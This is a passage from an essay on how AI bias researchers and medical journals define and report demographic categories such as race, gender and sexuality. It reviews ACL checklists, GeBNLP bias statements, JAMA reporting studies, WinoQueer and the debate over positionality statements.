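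The National Academies say researchers should not merge small groups only to gain statistical power. They also say researchers should not draw conclusions about leftover groups or put people in a category called "Other" or "non-White". They allow a merger with a scientific reason, for example if two small populations live in the same polluted area. Without such a reason, a researcher whose dataset includes nine Pacific Islanders should describe them and explain why the analysis excludes them. This rule is probably right for claims about particular groups. If a study has to merge people to report an overall figure, it can call them "remaining participants", a label the National Academies suggest, without drawing conclusions about them.

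Researchers also need a rule for classifying people who choose more than one race, and their choice of rule can affect everyone else's results. In one study of men with HIV, the gap in stigma between Black and white men was statistically significant under some ways of classifying multiracial men but not others. For example, suppose an audit finds that a system wrongly flags 60 of 200 people who chose only "Black", 60 of 400 who chose only "white", and 20 of 50 who chose both.

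| Rule for people who chose both | Black rate | White rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 30% | 15% | 15 points |
| Count them as Black | 32% | 15% | 17 points |
| Count them as white | 30% | 17.8% | 12.2 points |
| Count them in both groups | 32% | 17.8% | 14.2 points |

The National Academies recommend choosing a rule that suits the research question or comparing the results under several rules. Comparing results is easy in an AI audit, because recalculating four gaps takes a few lines of code.

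### What NLP conferences ask for

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs leading NLP conferences, has asked for some of this information for years. Under the *Ethics Review Questions* for its 2021 conference, reviewers considered whether papers that used characteristics such as gender or race as variables relied on self-identification and explained how their categories related to the research question.

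Authors who submit papers through ACL Rolling Review, the association's shared reviewing system, now complete a checklist on responsible research. In the section on annotators and other human participants, they should say whether people reported their own characteristics or someone inferred them, and justify the categories. A researcher who tests a model with a list of identity words and recruits no participants could skip that section. Authors who analyse bias must also consider which definition of bias they are using, but they can define bias without defining the groups.

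Authors may answer "No" to a checklist question if they give a reason, but the organisers may reject a paper without review if its authors systematically fail to give reasons or point to the relevant sections. Starting with EMNLP 2025, accepted papers include the completed checklist as an appendix, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Readers who can't find a definition in the main text can check the appendix.

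### A model paragraph

Imagine a study of whether a moderation program wrongly flags harmless posts because of their authors' sexuality. A vague description of the groups might read:

> We evaluate bias against the LGBTQ+ community. Following prior work, we select posts that contain identity terms related to sexuality and compare them with a control group. We acknowledge that sexuality is complex and that our list of terms is not exhaustive.

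A better description would be:

> We use "sexuality" to mean the word people use for their own sexual orientation, not their attractions or behaviour. We chose this meaning because our claim is about people who tell others their orientation. Our categories are lesbian, gay, bisexual, asexual and straight. We use written self-description as a proxy, so a post belongs to a category if its author uses one of the words in Appendix A to describe themselves. Two annotators applied this rule to every post (kappa 0.86), and posts that fit two categories count in both. We report posts by people who call themselves queer separately, because the word can also describe gender. We exclude "transgender" because it describes gender, and we give no rate for pansexual people because we found only 14 of their posts. People rarely write that they are straight, so we also compare each group with posts that mention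 no orientation. Our results do not show how the program treats people who never mention their sexuality, or posts that other people write about gay people.

The vague version leaves open whose posts the researchers studied. "My brother is gay" contains an identity term, but its author may be straight. Suppose the program flags 10% of 600 harmless posts by people who call themselves gay, and 30% of 400 harmless posts about gay people by others. A study using the vague version would report a rate of 18%, which many readers would take as the rate for gay users. Under the better description, the rate would cover only the posts by people who call themselves gay, and would be 10%.

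The acknowledgement at the end of the vague version doesn't help, because it omits both which identities are missing and why. Readers can easily check the better version's reason for giving no pansexual rate. If the program had flagged three of the 14 posts, the rate would be 21% with a standard error of 11 points.

People can still object to the better version. They might argue that attraction matters more than labels, or that the study should include more identities, but they would know exactly what to change if they repeated the study. Researchers who label posts this way also need to check the website's terms, since some sites forbid inferring users' sexual orientation.

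If a study only swaps words in test sentences, its documentation can be much shorter: "We measure how the program's score changes when 'gay' replaces 'straight' in 200 sentences. We make no claim about gay or straight users."

Dataset makers can't predict every use of their data, so where privacy allows, they can publish people's original answers next to the grouped categories to let others group them differently. If Larson had released only Gender F and Gender M, nobody could have separated the person who wrote "Cis Male" from those who wrote "Male".

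### A protocol for literature surveys

Surveyors who check whether papers define their categories are also assigning labels, so they need the same kind of documentation. Larson asks researchers who label people's gender to publish their instructions and report how well the labelers agreed. A survey of papers could apply this in seven steps:

1. Before reading the papers, write down the surveyors' own definition of the category and what will count as a stated definition.
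2. Make a codebook, a list of codes with rules for using them, that treats the concept, categories, assignment rule, proxy and reasons as separate items.
3. For each item, record what the paper states and what the coder infers in different columns.
4. Quote the passage behind each answer, and check appendices and published checklists as well as the main text.
5. Allow "not stated" for every item, and "not applicable" where the paper's claim doesn't need the item.
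6. Test the codebook on a few papers outside the sample, then have two people code the sample independently and report their agreement on each item.
7. Publish the codebook, the surveyors' definition and both coders' answers for every paper.

Separate items make some hard cases easier. Take the earlier example of a paper that calls gender "a social construct" in passing and then counts pronouns. Two readers might disagree about whether it defines gender, but they could probably agree on this record:

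| Item | Stated | Inferred | Passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | A social construct | None | "Gender is a social construct" |
| Categories | Not stated | Women and men | "We count *he* and *she*" |
| Assignment rule | Not stated | "She" means a woman, "he" a man | "We count *he* and *she*" |
| Proxy | Pronouns | None | "We count *he* and *she*" |
| Reason for the categories | Not stated | None | None |

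The surveyors don't have to decide how much counts as a definition. A reader who accepts a passing remark can count this paper as defining gender, and a stricter reader can require all five items.

If two coders read, say, 50 papers and record whether each one states a concept, they should calculate their agreement before they discuss their differences.

| | Second coder: stated | Second coder: not stated |
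|---|---|---|
| **First coder: stated** | 17 | 3 |
| **First coder: not stated** | 7 | 23 |

The two coders agree on 40 of the 50 papers (80%), and Cohen's kappa is about 0.60. The surveyors should also report that 17 papers (34%) state a concept according to both coders and 27 (54%) according to at least one. The claim "most papers don't define gender" would be true by the first count but false by the second.

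It would help if the two coders disagreed about the category itself. Coders who both accept Butler's theory may agree because they share assumptions that aren't in the codebook. If one accepts Butler's view of gender and the other Byrne's, and they still record the same answers, their agreement probably comes from the written rules.

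## Whether requiring definitions improves research

Researchers can add a definition to a finished paper, so requiring one could help readers without affecting how researchers work. In 2020, the organisers of GeBNLP, a workshop on gender bias in language technology, introduced a rule of roughly this kind.

### The bias statement

In their call for papers, *COLING 2nd Workshop on Gender Bias for Natural Language Processing* (2020), the GeBNLP organisers required every paper to include a "bias statement" that defined which system behaviours it counted as bias and explained why those behaviours were harmful, in what ways and to whom. The organisers adapted these questions from Blodgett and colleagues and did not ask authors to define gender.

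Some authors would have had to take a position on gender anyway. The organisers' advice, later republished in *How to Write a Bias Statement* (Hardmeier, Costa-jussà and colleagues, 2021), warns against saying only that biased software contributes to social injustice. The better alternatives it offers include the statement that software harms transgender and nonbinary people when it treats gender as fixed and binary, because it erases or excludes them. But the one complete sample statement, about software that links occupations to women or men, refers to "male and female gender" and never explains what gender is. This sample accompanies a paper from the first workshop, before the organisers required statements, so authors can evidently write a good statement for research they have already finished.

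The organisers also recruited reviewers from the humanities and social sciences. Each paper went to one of them, who paid particular attention to the bias statement, while specialists in language technology did most of the other reviewing. Hardmeier and colleagues report that authors liked the arrangement and that several received useful suggestions and reading from these reviewers. They give no other evidence of an effect, and don't report how many papers changed, or how. The workshop introduced the statements and the new reviewers in the same year, so the benefit may have come mostly from the reviewers rather than the statements.

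A before-and-after comparison would have been hard to interpret with so few papers. GeBNLP accepted 12 of 19 submissions in 2020 (*The Second Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*). If six of 12 papers had defined gender one year and nine of 12 the next, the rise of 25 percentage points would have had a standard error of about 19 points.

Devinney and colleagues, who praise the statements for making authors' assumptions visible to reviewers, were close to the project. One of them served on the programme committee, and all three had a paper in the proceedings. They single out a 2021 paper on Wikipedia by Falenska and Çetinoğlu, whose statement connects the bias to people's lives and explains exactly why the study covers only two genders. The explanation did not widen the study, but it let readers judge the reason for the limit.

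### Medical journals' rules on race

In August 2021, the publisher of *JAMA*, a leading American medical journal, issued new guidance on reporting race and ethnicity. According to *How is ethnicity reported, described, and analysed in health research*, authors must report which categories they used and how, and from what data, they classified people, but are only encouraged to theorise how ethnicity relates to health. The guidance is therefore mainly a test of requiring authors to state their categories and how they assigned people to them, and a much weaker test of requiring them to define the underlying concept.

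Flanagin, Cintron and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Reporting Race and Ethnicity in Medical Journals*, looked at every major research article that *JAMA*, *JAMA Internal Medicine* and *JAMA Pediatrics* published in three periods of three months each. Two reviewers assessed each article independently. Of the 258 articles, 249 involved human participants.

| What the articles reported | Early 2019 | Mid-2021, just before the guidance | Early 2022 |
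|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' race or ethnicity | 49 of 86 (57%) | 42 of 77 (55%) | 58 of 86 (67%) |
| How researchers determined it | 19 of 49 (39%) | 21 of 42 (50%) | 43 of 58 (74%) |
| Who belonged to the "other" category | 8 of 30 (27%) | 19 of 27 (70%) | 28 of 33 (85%) |
| Categories in alphabetical order | 4 of 48 (8%) | 7 of 42 (17%) | 50 of 54 (93%) |

The most important change here is in the second row, where the share of articles explaining how researchers had determined race rose by 24 points after the guidance (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 43 points). The share had already risen by 11 points in the roughly 28 months before it. At that pace, it would have gained only about three more points by early 2022, so something probably sped up the change.

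Flanagin and colleagues had no comparison journals, so the improvement can't be confidently attributed to the guidance, though that is the obvious explanation. They mention that medicine was also paying more attention to racism in those years, and most of the improvement in the row about "other" came before the final guidance. Three of the study's authors had also written the guidance.

By far the largest change was in listing groups alphabetically, which avoids putting the majority group first. A copy editor can make this change without consulting the authors. Explaining how a study determined race is harder because someone has to find out, but the authors may just have looked up how a hospital recorded race and added a sentence to a finished study. Flanagin and colleagues could not tell whether changes were made during peer review or in later editing, and they did not examine whether anyone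 had collected or analysed data differently.

Results from another specialty were much worse. Rajeswaren, Croniger and colleagues (2025), in *Adherence to Updated Race and Ethnicity Reporting Guidance in Ophthalmology Journals*, checked 525 articles from three leading eye journals, published two to three years after the guidance. Of these, 285 reported race or ethnicity. Among those 285:

- 170 (60%) gave the source of the classifications
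- 116 (41%) gave a reason for collecting the data
- 91 (32%) said who had identified participants' race or ethnicity
- 66 (23%) listed the categories alphabetically

Only one of the three journals, *JAMA Ophthalmology*, belongs to the publisher that issued the guidance, and these totals combine all three. The low figure for alphabetical order, compared with 93% in the *JAMA* study, suggests that the guidance has much less effect where editors don't apply it. The share of articles that confused race with ethnicity did fall, from 38% in an earlier study of the same journals in 2019 to 19%. The review left out studies that used AI to predict outcomes or learn from datasets, so it doesn't show how well medical AI papers follow the guidance.

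Encouragement alone may not achieve much. *Racial and Ethnic Representation Reporting in Orthopaedic Research* found that 23.9% of studies reported race in a journal that encouraged it, compared with 17.4% and 16.3% in two journals with no such guideline. The journals may differ in other ways, including the kinds of study they publish. But one of the two without a guideline, the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, has required authors to report race and ethnicity since January 2024, which makes a better test possible:

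effect = (change at the journal with the new rule) − (change at the other journals)

If the share of articles reporting race rose from 16% to 56% at this journal and from 20% to 35% at the others, the estimated effect would be 40 − 15 = 25 percentage points. Subtracting the change at the other journals removes any trend that affected all the journals equally. Flanagin and colleagues could not make this correction.

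Journals also differ in what they require. *Addressing ethical challenges in the reporting of race and ethnicity population descriptors* examined 27 neuroscience journals and found that 21 gave authors some guidance, though four of those gave it only for clinical trials. Most of the guidelines tell authors to define the categories they report but not how to define them, so an author might think that "participants were Asian, Black or white" was enough.

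### Checking whether authors did what they reported

Medical journals often require authors to submit a checklist as well. For randomised trials, it is usually from CONSORT, a set of reporting standards. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018) point out that many published trials still follow the standards poorly, which may mean that compulsory checklists have little effect. In *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*, they compared authors' checklists with the papers themselves.

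Someone could do the same in language technology, now that EMNLP publishes authors' checklists. They would check each paper whose authors answered that they had justified their demographic categories, and record whether the justification was there. In Scheuerman and colleagues' audit of face databases, only four of 33 came with an explanation of their gender labels, which gives a rough idea of how often dataset makers explain such labels without a requirement.

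An experiment would be more informative than an audit. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, randomly divided 24 manuscripts about clinical trials into two groups, and an expert checked the completeness of reporting in one group. A conference could run a larger version in which reviewers check the definitions in half the submissions. The experiment would need to record whether authors changed their categories, data or claims, because counting added sentences would mostly measure whether authors complied with the requirement.

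### Two projects with explicit definitions

The best example of a definition changing the research is still Devinney and colleagues' news project, which used a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur in the same texts. The researchers found almost no nonbinary people in their data and collected more text. If they hadn't checked the data, they might have published words about mixed groups of women and men as a finding about nonbinary people.

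They credit defining gender at the start, which let them compare their methods with the definition as they worked. If they had written the definition only when they submitted the paper, they would probably have found the problem too late to collect more text. So they want explicit definitions to become part of research culture and not "a checkbox when submitting a paper".

This is the researchers' own account of one project, and they favour explicit definitions. Someone who wanted to include nonbinary people might have noticed that the words were wrong even without a stated theory of gender, though the definition gave the team something specific to look for.

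The second project is WinoQueer, a 2023 benchmark by Felkner and colleagues for bias against queer people. Hobbs praises it for making its theory of sexuality clear and reporting separate results for each identity. Felkner and colleagues drew on social media posts and news articles about queer topics. But their method, taken from CrowS-Pairs, tests a model by comparing each sentence about a queer identity with one about "a corresponding non-LGBTQ+ identity". Hobbs objects that this makes heterosexuality the standard for comparison and assumes that every queer identity has a matching opposite.

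The objection to the standard seems too strong. Testing whether a model treats gay people worse than straight people requires comparing the two, and Hobbs also rightly criticises tests that leave heterosexuality out. Including straight people in a comparison doesn't imply that they are normal, just as comparing women's pay with men's doesn't imply that men are normal.

The objection to matching opposites is better. An asexual man who falls in love only with women may call himself both asexual and straight, so "straight" is not the opposite of "asexual". Comparing every group only with straight people can also miss differences among queer identities. Suppose a model gives a hostile sentence about gay people a higher probability than the same sentence about straight people in 60% of pairs, and the figure for bisexual people is also 60%. The same model might still give the "bisexual" version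 a higher probability than the "gay" version in 80% of pairs, because the test counts only which sentence is more probable and ignores the size of the difference. With six identities, a researcher could test all 15 possible pairs instead of only the five that include straight people.

A clear theory of sexuality didn't lead Felkner and colleagues to that design, and it didn't have to, because a definition can specify who belongs to each group without specifying which groups to compare. In the news project, the definition helped because the researchers checked their data against it. The corresponding check for WinoQueer would have been to ask whether "straight" was the opposite of each identity on the list.

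### The dispute over positionality statements

Many researchers face a related demand to write positionality statements, which describe parts of their background or beliefs that might affect their work. Devinney and colleagues, for example, state that they are white academics in Sweden and that this influences how they think about race and immigration.

Savolainen, Casey and McBrayer (2023), in *Positionality and Its Problems*, argue that scholars should avoid these statements, for three reasons:

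1. Nobody can write a credible one, because an author's position also limits what the author can see about it.
2. Science reduces bias through a collective search for truth, which doesn't depend on anyone's biography.
3. Asking scholars to disclose personal information weakens the practices that keep research impartial.

In an opinion piece for UnHerd, Savolainen (2023) called many of the statements "cringeworthy" and thought their real purpose was to signal support for "social justice" ideology and loyalty to certain groups.

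Karhulahti (2024), in *Positionality statements in science*, defends a limited use of positionality statements. An anthropologist taking notes in a village can record only a small part of what happens, so readers need to know something about who chose what to write down. Similarly, a Korean researcher and one from outside Korea who analyse the same interviews with Korean patients may each notice things the other would miss.

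On this view, authors should mention only what could plausibly affect the study. In a psychiatric interview study, for example, a researcher's clinical training may matter and their gender may not. Karhulahti accepts that readers can't fully verify such statements, but replies that they can't fully verify reports of discarded data either. Karhulahti also opposes making the statements compulsory, so the disagreement with Savolainen and colleagues is mostly about whether the statements are ever worth writing.

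Wonkhe's *positionality statements are relevant for all research* goes further and argues for including these statements in quantitative studies too, where an appearance of neutrality can hide the researcher's role.

Some of the harshest criticism of positionality statements comes from scholars who care about power and inequality. Gani and Khan (2024), in *Positionality statements as a function of coloniality*, argue that confessing privilege can reify the hierarchies it is supposed to expose. *Thinking through the micro-politics of disclosure/exposure while researching race and gender* describes short statements as stylistic exercises that give an illusion of commitment. *Complicity or accountability* criticizes global health researchers for now routinely listing their identities as if that alone made their work reflective.

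The statements can also put people at risk. *Increasing disability inclusion through self-relevant research* warns that researchers with invisible disabilities may feel pressure to reveal them when it isn't safe. Devinney and colleagues have the same worry about minority researchers in general. Although they published their own reflections on their position, they recommend only that researchers think about theirs throughout a project, not that they publish the result.

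### Which objections apply to definitions

Most of Savolainen and colleagues' case against positionality statements doesn't apply to definitions, because a positionality statement describes the author and a definition describes a variable. Readers can't test whether an author's upbringing affected the results, but they can repeat a count if the paper says that it counted everyone called "she" as a woman. A stated definition may still be misleading, as when IBM claimed to record biological sex from photographs in its face dataset, but readers could find that problem in the documentation.

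The second reason actually supports requiring definitions. If science corrects bias collectively, other researchers need to know how a study formed its groups before they can correct its bias. Savolainen and colleagues themselves want journals to insist on "methodological transparency and rigor", and a study of racial bias could hardly be transparent without explaining who counted as Black.

The worry about exposing a researcher's identity also mostly disappears, since a gay researcher and a straight one can write the same definition of sexuality, but definitions can still reveal opinions. An American with a federal grant might hesitate to describe gender as socially constructed after Executive Order 14168. A researcher who defines women by sex might expect a hostile review at GeBNLP, whose organisers gave a condemnation of binary gender labels as an example of good writing. Reviewers can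 reduce this risk by judging whether the definition fits the claim, not whether they agree with it.

A more serious problem is that a definition can serve to signal allegiance, as both "gender is a social construct" and "sex is binary" can. A paper that counts "he" and "she" could include either sentence without changing anything else in it. A reviewer could ask the authors what they would have done or concluded differently under another definition. If the answer is nothing, the paper probably doesn't need the sentence.

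Authors could treat a requirement to define social categories as box-ticking. Papers on gender bias have increasingly acknowledged that gender isn't binary while still using binary methods, and the medical journals improved most at listing categories in alphabetical order. A conference that required a paragraph headed "Definition of gender" would almost certainly get one from every author, and many would copy it from an earlier paper. Copying is fine if the same definition suits both studies. To check that it does, reviewers would have to compare the paragraph with the data, which takes more time than checking that the paragraph exists.

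Gani and Khan's worry about reification also applies to definitions, since a definition of race repeats racial categories, as Benthall and Haynes feared. But a study that compares racial groups uses those categories whether or not it defines them. Adding that a police officer assigned people to the categories at least reminds readers that the assignment was someone's decision.

How much work a definition takes depends on the data. Researchers who recruit their own participants know what they asked and can describe it in a sentence or two. Researchers using an old dataset may spend days looking for an answer that nobody recorded, as Mickel's form for the COMPAS records shows. They can still publish if a journal accepts "unknown", provided the paper limits its claims accordingly, but some will guess if the journal insists on an answer.
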